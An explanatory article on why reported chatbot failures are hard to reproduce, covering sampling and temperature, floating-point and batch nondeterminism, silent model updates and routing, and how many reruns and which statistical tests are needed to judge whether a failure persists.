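# Reproducing reported failures in stochastic and silently updated language models

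## What does it mean to reproduce a chatbot failure?

Reproducing a chatbot failure means getting a chatbot to go wrong again in the way someone reported. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a statistical system that learned from large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. People who get a harmful, false or absurd answer often post a screenshot of it. Others type the same question, get a sensible answer, and conclude that the first person made it up or that the company has fixed the problem. Either may be true, but chatbots also give different answers to the same question for ordinary reasons, so two honest people can disagree about what a chatbot does.

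A reported failure is an output that someone says a chatbot produced and that they judge wrong or harmful. It is a single event, but people usually want to know whether it has a lasting cause. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, distinguishes an incident, which is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, from a flaw, which is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows such a breach. Software developers face a similar difficulty with bugs they cannot reproduce, which they label "works for me". *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) cites an estimate that about 17% of reported bugs may be non-reproducible.

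In a hypothetical case, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid painkiller to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot gives ten times the right dose, and the parent posts a screenshot. The true failure rate for this prompt is 2%, meaning that if someone sent the same question repeatedly under the same conditions, an average of 2 in every 100 answers would contain a dangerously high dose. Nobody involved knows this rate. A journalist sees the post, enters the question once, gets the right dose, and writes that the chatbot handles it correctly.

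### From the question to the answer

The model received much more than the one sentence the parent typed. A chatbot is a deployed system that includes the model and the instructions, filters, search tools, memory and serving software around it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) splits such a system into nine layers, from the box where the user types to the display of the answer. An outsider can hold some of these layers fixed and roughly imitate others, but cannot see the rest, including the exact version of the model.

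Software first identifies the account that sent the message. It then routes the message, which means sending it to one of several models, settings or groups of servers. The account's subscription plan, its active features and any experiment the provider has enrolled it in can all affect this choice.

Then the software assembles the full input. It starts with the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. *System prompts*, a page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the current date as an example of what this text supplies. So if the parent asks on Tuesday and the journalist on Wednesday, the two inputs differ even if the typed words are identical. Anthropic also revises the prompt from time to time, and for its current models it publishes only one version of the core text, used in some chats with web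 search off. After the system prompt, the software adds the user's standing instructions, whatever the product has stored in memory from past chats, and the conversation so far. If the parent had asked about an adult's dose ten messages earlier, the input would include that question.

The model handles all this as tokens, which are short pieces of text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Sampling means picking that token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that when the answer reaches the number, the model assigns 98% to the right figure and 2% to one ten times as large. The parent then got the wrong figure through a single unlucky draw, and the rest of the answer,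 including the advice about the measuring syringe, continues from it. Real failures need not depend on one token like this, but the wrong answer can still be among the possible answers all along, with a small probability.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Most people who use a chatbot cannot change this setting. A guide from the University of Virginia lists it as available only through the application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send requests to a model.

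An output filter, a component separate from the model, can also block or replace the finished text before it reaches the screen. According to OpenAI's *chat streaming* reference, when the company's filters flag content and the system omits it, programmers see the stop reason "content_filter" in the response. A filter that let the parent's answer through might well block the next one like it.

A model's name can also mislead, because the same name may refer to different versions over time. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, normally with its own dated or numbered identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests to "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Aliases and snapshots can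 have similar names. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. *Silent Updates* lists the latter as an alias at one point, but identifies it correctly later.

The software around a model may affect its answers. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the ordinary chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and through the matching APIs, within seconds of each other. They tested seven systems on nine standard tests, with five trials per question. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding approximate copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap, and neither temperature nor the amount of reasoning accounted for it. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels served the same snapshot, so part of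 the gap may come from the model itself. Either way, a developer who tests the parent's question through the API is testing a system similar but not identical to the app on the parent's phone, so a correct dose from the API is weaker evidence about the app than it seems.

### Three aims under one word

The strictest standard for reproducing a failure is getting the same text again, word for word. Computational scientists have long asked for something like it. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the idea to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data and getting the same output, a check he thought a clerk could carry out. This is nearly always the wrong test for a chatbot. If the parent's answer ran to 150 tokens, each with a 95% chance of following the ones before it, the chance of getting the whole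 text again would be 0.95 to the power of 150, or about one in 2,200. A correct answer with the same length and token probabilities would be just as hard to reproduce. Exact identity makes sense for stored copies. Leaving silent model updates aside, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes this distinction for research data, applying exact reproduction to archived outputs and counting fresh outputs as statistical replications.

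Someone who doubts the screenshot usually wants something looser: the same kind of failure under the same conditions. Measurement science calls this kind of agreement repeatability. Plesser quotes the standard definition, which requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system and place, over a short span of time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) adapt the idea to language models in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. They argue that any single run is one draw from a distribution of possible results, so a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution. For the dose question, that distribution is 98% safe answers and 2% dangerous ones. A rerun sends the same prompt once more and gives one draw from it. A replication is an attempt to recreate the conditions of the reported failure and see whether it recurs, which usually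 takes many reruns.

With this looser aim, the tester has to decide what counts as the same failure, which a word-for-word comparison doesn't require. Perhaps an answer that gives five times the right dose should count along with one that gives ten times. An answer that gets the dose right but the interval between doses wrong is harder to classify. The tester should decide this before looking at any outputs, because afterwards it is easy to adjust the category to get the result they hoped for.

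Other parents, however, will type different sentences, on different days and from different accounts, so a person who worries about them wants to know whether the failure also occurs under those conditions. Plesser takes an example from a chemistry textbook, in which one student measures a solution five times in a row with the same glassware, and then five people measure it in five laboratories. The textbook gives the total spread, s_R, by the formula s_R² = s_r² + s_L², where s_r is the spread within one laboratory and s_L is the spread between laboratories. With chatbots, the users, wordings, apps and dates correspond to the laboratories. The failure rate could be 2% for this parent, zero for a neighbour and 10% for somebody else.

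Changing the conditions doesn't always make the answers vary more. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu and scored their similarity in meaning from 0 to 1. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.962 when the question was reworded, but 0.932 when the prompt was identical. The study found no significant difference for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These scores offer little reassurance in the dose case, because two answers that differ in a single digit, which is enough to harm the child, would probably score as nearly identical in meaning.

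The established names for these aims have switched meanings. In the definitions that Plesser quotes, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, used "replicability" for a different team's success with the original setup. In the definitions that *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) takes from the same society, this is called "reproducibility". *Reflections* adds that repeating a study on a commercial model that has since changed fits neither definition. Anyone testing a chatbot failure from a month-old screenshot is in roughly the same position. Stating what stayed the same and what changed is safer than relying on either term. It also helps to treat reproducibility as a matter of degree, as *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* does when it defines it as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of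 its replications.

### Why the failure may not come back

The journalist asked once and got the right dose, but chance alone could explain that. If the chatbot fails 2% of the time, a single rerun under perfectly matched conditions gives a safe answer 98 times in 100. Wang and colleagues ran the same questions repeatedly through the chat pages, and two runs agreed on being right or wrong 94.8% of the time, so in about one pair in twenty, one answer was right and the other wrong. They used test questions and the models of spring 2026, so the figure does not carry over to painkiller questions or current models, but it gives a rough idea of how often answers change between runs.

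The journalist may also have sent a different input. Retyping a question from a screenshot can introduce small changes, and the screenshot may leave out earlier messages that mattered. Rahman and colleagues examined 576 non-reproducible bug reports from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming tool, and identified eleven factors that make bugs hard to reproduce, including missing information. They also cite a finding that 49% of bug reports contain no steps for reproducing the bug.

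The same words may also have been sent under a different configuration. The parent's account may hold stored memories or standing instructions that shape the answer, an effect known as personalization. Or the provider may be partway through a staged rollout, in which some users, regions or plans get a change before others. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce the start of a staged rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, so two people who compared answers that week may have been using different models.

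Between the post and the test, the provider may also have moved to a new snapshot, edited the system prompt or adjusted a filter. Using a fixed snapshot does not fully prevent this, since Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model's identifier and weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for a change in behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. A quiet patch is an unannounced change that stops a publicised failure from recurring. People who try to reproduce software bugs often face the same problem with announced updates, and many of the reports that Rahman and colleagues read concerned faults that newer releases might already have fixed.

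Finally, the parent may have altered or invented the report. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot. Cropping the screenshot is even easier, and could remove a message that asked for a deliberately wrong dose. The eleven factors for software bugs do not include forgery, presumably because few people gain from faking a browser crash. They do include a related problem, which is that the reporter misunderstood what the software was supposed to do. Similarly, a parent might misread the strength printed on the bottle and think a correct dose was wrong.

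More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a single rerun cannot distinguish between them. If nothing has changed and the parent is honest, the journalist has a 98% chance of seeing a safe answer. If the provider repaired the fault that morning, or if the parent forged the screenshot, the chance is close to 100%. Because a safe answer is almost equally likely under every explanation, seeing one is almost no evidence against the parent.

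Even repeated testing may not show why a system's behaviour varies. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes small tests of deployed systems, including a 30-day series of probes with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the language, the serving context and the date, but the study could not cleanly attribute the variation to a particular cause because no public record tied the running system to a specific evaluated version. The provider is better placed to inspect the system, but it has to know which one the person used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it and the person's location. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

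## Why does the same prompt give different answers, even at temperature zero?

The same prompt gives different answers mainly because the software picks each token at random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that random choice, but tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change the answer.

### How temperature changes the odds

For every token it could produce next, the model computes a score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing each one by the temperature T:

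p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only two candidates, their probabilities at a given T depend on the gap between their logits. If the gap is 2, the less likely token has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2/T)), which is about 12% at T = 1 and about 1.8% at T = 0.5. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, and the other token has a probability of 0.

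Temperature therefore changes how often a failure appears. Suppose the 2% chance of a tenfold overdose in the parent's case applies at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the overdose would appear in about one answer out of 2,400, and at T = 0 it would never appear. At T = 2 it would appear in one answer out of eight. A developer who tests at temperature 0 because it seems more rigorous could find nothing wrong with a system that gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of fifty. Conversely, if the wrong figure had a 60% chance at T = 1, it would appear every time at T = 0. Testing a reported failure at the temperature the product uses is better, if the tester can find out what that is.

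A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a different word near the start can change the rest of the answer. One answer to the parent might begin with the dose, while another might begin with "First" and work through the calculation before giving a number. The chance of a wrong figure could be quite different in the two answers.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Answers still vary at temperature 0 because the logits themselves can change slightly from one request to the next.

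Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding happens after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair still rounds to 1,000, but the second pair makes 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

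The order of the additions depends on the kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and divides the work of adding long lists of numbers among the GPU's many processors. Most large language models run on GPUs. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a list of four numbers. When the GPU has only one list to add, it has processors to spare, so the kernel splits the list in half between two processors, then combines the results. When there are four lists, each processor can add whole lists from start to finish. The kernel picks whichever method is faster, and the two methods round differently, like the two ways of adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4.

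The number of lists the GPU has to add depends on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. Providers process requests in batches to make better use of the hardware, and new requests join the batch and finished ones leave it between one token and the next. So the parent's question might share a GPU with thirty other requests in the evening, and the journalist's with five the next morning. What the other users typed doesn't seem to matter. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, kept one request fixed while changing the others in its batch, and found that adding requests generally changed the fixed request's results but that the wording of the others never did.

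These differences are usually far too small to change the answer, and do so only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one question that matched until the next word could be either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software chose "have" and the two answers diverged.

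In the dose example, the correct figure leads by 98% to 2%, and rounding would almost certainly not reverse that. But rounding could change an earlier word that was nearly tied with another, and the dose that follows could then change too. A failure can therefore come and go at temperature 0 even if the wrong figure is far less likely than the right one in the answer the tester sees.

### The argument over concurrency

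Many programmers instead attribute this variation to a GPU's processors, which work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. If each processor adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of the additions can change from run to run. Under this explanation, answers would vary even on a server with only one user.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, the engineer Horace He argued that floating-point numbers and parallel processing do not by themselves explain the differences. His evidence includes a short test that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU. The GPU uses floating-point numbers and many processors at once, but every result is identical to the last bit. The kernels (GPU programs) that produce a model's answers typically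 contain no atomic adds, which combine partial results in whatever order the processors finish. Programmers have found ways to combine partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

A second test runs a multiplication on one row of numbers, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differ in the same way each time. So if a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would give the same answers twice. A single user cannot arrange this because they don't control the other requests. Thinking Machines adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

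Cankaya's tests mostly support this account. Repeated runs gave identical results when the type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The exception was some models with compressed weights, which used a kernel that contains atomic adds. Their results changed between runs even when nothing else did. Concurrency can therefore cause variation, but Cankaya found that such kernels have become rare in modern serving software.

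### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 of them gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 versions came from answers that said Queens and diverged later.

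The first difference between the answers was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. The number of different texts therefore doesn't measure how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. But a single rerun at temperature 0 can't be relied on to reproduce the exact text in a screenshot, because even the most common answer had less than an 8% chance of appearing.

For *LLM-42*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They ran each request alone, then again while the server was handling several at once. The two answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But once one token differed, most pairs had almost no matching tokens immediately afterwards. The study compared tokens position by position, so one extra word can make two similar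 sentences count as completely different.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Yuan and colleagues examined whether the answers were still correct. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven.

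The table gives their results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviations measure how much accuracy and answer length varied across the 12 configurations. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy, FP32 (percentage points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
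|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The abstract describes the first figure as up to 9% variation in accuracy. That figure is a standard deviation across 12 results, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been at least 17 points. The variation is this large partly because the test is so small that each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point in BF16. Yet over 90% of its answers there differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This suggests that the wording changes much more often than the correctness, although answers that became right could partly offset those that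 became wrong in the average.

Reasoning models probably vary more because their long answers contain many more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties are common in these models. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to the much larger models behind current chatbots. The Feynman experiment shows that a 235-billion-parameter model can also vary, but it does not measure accuracy.

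Averaging many random runs reduces the problem. At a temperature of 0.7, with 64 runs of each AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across six configurations. The server's rounding therefore affects an estimate of how often a chatbot fails, averaged over many runs, less than it affects a single answer at temperature 0.

### What it takes to get the same answer every time

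To fix this, Thinking Machines proposed batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in normal mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal.

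Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta and may reduce performance. The page's example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With the same seed and the same logits, the software makes the same random choices, so an exact replay does not require temperature 0.

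These modes do not work equally well for every model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test of SGLang's mode that varied the batches over 50 trials and counted the different outputs. Qin, Du and colleagues used a stricter test in *Vosti* (2026), comparing every bit of the logits. They also varied how the server split up long prompts and whether it reused saved work from earlier requests, since either can change the order of the additions. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes had mismatches in every type of test, and in one setup vLLM's logits matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so its mode may not support Gemma 3. A mismatch in the logits does not always change the words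 in the output. Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built and partly verified with mathematical proofs, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models.

A provider might also object to slowing down every user for the few who need an exact replay. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed determinism, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the normal fast way and checks them before the user sees them. The checker processes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If it produces a different token, the system keeps everything before that point, substitutes the checker's token and continues from there.

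In the same situation, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% less than the normal mode. When every request needed determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads that Gond and colleagues tested, and 6% slower in that one. It recomputed at most about 11% of the tokens. CoRun instead fills empty places in the batch with dummy data, so that the batch stays the same size at each step of generating the answer. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant methods.

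A provider could also keep its fast kernels and record the batch size at each step. Cankaya argues that the batch sizes, together with facts that rarely change, such as the hardware and software versions, would be enough to recompute an answer exactly, except where the computation uses atomic adds. A provider that kept these records could check a reported answer later without slowing its service.

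Most of these methods assume that the second request runs on the same type of GPU as the first. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, designed kernels that gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for the largest part of the computation. Their tests also ran into a simpler problem, because the standard system prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the date. When the tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers. This looked like a hardware fault until the researchers held the date constant.

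For now, determinism is mainly available to people who run a model themselves. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers largely used it for debugging and verification, not for serving real users. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception. According to Cankaya, the technical report for its V4 models describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. But having such kernels does not guarantee identical answers for people who use DeepSeek's chatbot.

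Some hosted models do not accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, and that Haiku 5.5 can do the same. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page confirms that the available settings can differ between models. Testers using these models have to accept random sampling and run the prompt many times.

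Even a deterministic server allows a replay only while the provider keeps running the same snapshot and configuration. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for CoRun holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same. Providers regularly change some of these and eventually withdraw the snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, and ordinary requests to them now return an error, although researchers can apply for continued access. OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. After that, even someone who saved the exact prompt, settings and seed behind a failure in that snapshot will be unable to replay it through OpenAI's API.

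## How many reruns does it take before a missing failure means anything?

The number of reruns needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. That is about 150 reruns for a failure that appears in 2% of answers, and about 3,000 for one that appears in 0.1%. A tester who sees no failure in far fewer reruns has shown only that the failure isn't common.

### The chance of seeing the failure at least once

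Suppose every rerun has the same failure rate, p, and no rerun affects another. Each one then gives an acceptable answer with probability 1 − p, and n reruns in a row all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the parent's case p is 2%. If the journalist had asked ten times instead of once, the chance of ten safe answers would have been 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a 95% chance of seeing the overdose at least once, 0.98^n must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the journalist needs 149 reruns.

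| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10 reruns | In 20 reruns | In 100 reruns | Reruns for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

If the failure comes back even once in many reruns, the tester knows the system can produce it, but how often it does so is still very uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in 20 reruns is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

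### What zero failures can rule out

A real tester doesn't know p and has to work backwards from the results. After n reruns without a failure, the tester can ask how high the failure rate could be before such a clean run became surprising. If surprising means a chance of 5%, the tester has to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n reruns produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, more than 95% of tests this size would have produced at least one failure.

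In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and recommended it for samples larger than 30. For 20 clean reruns, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate, while the exact formula gives 13.9%. The journalist's single safe answer gives an upper bound of 95%, so it rules out only failure rates above that.

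If one chatbot passes 20 reruns and another passes 200, the upper bounds on their failure rates are about 14% and 1.5%. The first bound is higher only because that chatbot was tested less. Upper bounds aren't estimates of the failure rates, so the first chatbot isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare two risks can produce incoherent assessments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) adds that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations.

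### How much repeated answers vary in current systems

There is no typical failure rate to put into these formulas, because some prompts get nearly the same answer every time and others don't. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts to the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and the search engine Perplexity in July 2026. Each prompt called for a list, and they sent it 50 times to each product from each of two countries. Two answers to the same request had different first items 32% of the time. In about a quarter of the 1,200 combinations of prompt, product and country, the first item never changed.

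Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual prompts explained about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, product and country together explained less than 5%. So a tester can't use another medical question's failure rate and has to measure the rate for the reported prompt. The study measured only whether answers agreed, not whether they were right.

Models can also differ in how consistently they answer across reruns. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions as particular respondents, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 0.97 on one question, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60.

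Results can vary widely between runs for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues ran seven leading models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. They chose tasks that were hard for current models, so some of the 80 were tasks the models could not do at all.

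Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and about 0.5% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and failed nearly every time on others, which the average hides. A chatbot with a 2% failure rate across many medical questions could likewise fail on a few of them nearly every time.

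### Comparing two dates or two configurations

People often want to know whether a failure has become rarer, or whether it affects the app but not the API. Suppose a tester sees 6 failures in 20 reruns on Monday and none in 20 on Friday. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the day made no difference, so that the six failures could have fallen anywhere among the 40 reruns. The chance that all six fell on Monday is

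20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 ≈ 0.010

All six falling on Friday would have been just as striking, so the two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if nothing had changed, is about 0.02.

With 1 failure in 20 reruns on Monday and none in 20 on Friday, the p-value for a difference between the days is 1. The single failure had to fall on one of the two days, so the result is no evidence of a change. With 20 reruns a day, the tester needs at least five failures on one day and none on the other to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since four against none gives 0.11.

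Testing for rare failures therefore takes many more reruns. If the overdose rate fell from 2% to zero, the tester would need about 400 reruns on each date for an 80% chance of a significant result. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before testing. In their data, single runs of the whole test with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points could easily be chance.

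Even a real difference in failure rate between two dates may reflect drift rather than a repair. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) tracked which brands appeared in a chatbot's answers. Of 183 combinations of question and brand where the brand had appeared either always or never, 178 were unchanged on November 13 and none had reversed completely. The changes were concentrated in brands that appeared only some of the time. For example, the project management tool ClickUp fell from 69% of answers to 59% in three weeks. Testing a few related prompts on both dates helps, because if they shift by a similar amount, the change probably isn't specific to the reported failure.

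### When the reruns are not independent

All these calculations assume that the reruns are independent and have the same failure rate, and careless testing can break both assumptions.

The easiest mistake is to repeat the question in the same chat, where the model can see its earlier answers. In *B-score* (2025), Vo, Taesiri and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit 30 times in separate chats, and it chose 7 about 70% of the time. When they asked 30 times within one chat, each digit came up about 10% of the time. On hard factual questions, the share of the most common answer fell from 68% in separate chats to 39% in one chat. A tester should open a new chat for every rerun and switch off any memory of past chats. If the reported failure came after earlier messages, each new chat should include them, since *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimated that 44.7% of answers differ materially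 when the model gets only the last message.

Caching could also inflate the count. If a product saved its first answer and returned it to everyone who asked the same question, a hundred reruns would contain only one independent answer. The tester should save every answer and look for long ones that match word for word, which random sampling rarely produces. Identical long answers should count as one until reruns from another account or on another day show otherwise. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found few exact repeats, so caching probably had little effect on their results.

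Routing can cause a similar problem even when no two texts are identical. Suppose a provider sends 10% of sessions to a model that gives the overdose 20% of the time, and the rest to a model that never does. The overall failure rate is still 2%. But if all 149 reruns go through one session, there is a 90% chance that they all reach the safe model and none of them fail. If the provider routes each rerun separately, the chance of seeing a failure is back to 95%. A tester can't control the routing but can spread the reruns over several accounts and networks, note any model name on the screen, and report the results for each account separately.

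The time of a rerun may also affect its result. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no overall trend. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages, and together they moved the score by 0.14 from peak to trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may process requests less thoroughly when their servers are busy, but they had no data on server load. The study covers only one problem and one model. They also estimated the size of the cycles from the same peaks they had selected for being large, which tends to exaggerate it.

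Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the time between two runs did not affect how similar the answers were, but they collected all their data within four days. Spreading reruns over different hours and weekdays is still an easy precaution. When comparing two configurations, the tester should alternate between them so that both run under the same conditions. Comparisons between two dates should use the same hours and, if possible, the same day of the week.

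Large tests also often rely on another language model to decide which answers count as failures, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 78% chance of reporting at least one failure in 149 reruns of a system that never fails. If the grader misses half the real failures, a 2% failure rate appears to be 1%, and the tester needs 299 reruns instead of 149.

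Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. But some of that change came from the graders. Two AI graders agreed on 89% of the answers that both labelled. For one model, the share of requests with a changed verdict was 32% using one grader's labels and 27% using the other's.

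For the dose question, a simple program could extract the number of millilitres and compare it with a range the tester set in advance. A person should then read every answer the program flags and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which date or configuration each came from. Harder judgments need two people working separately.

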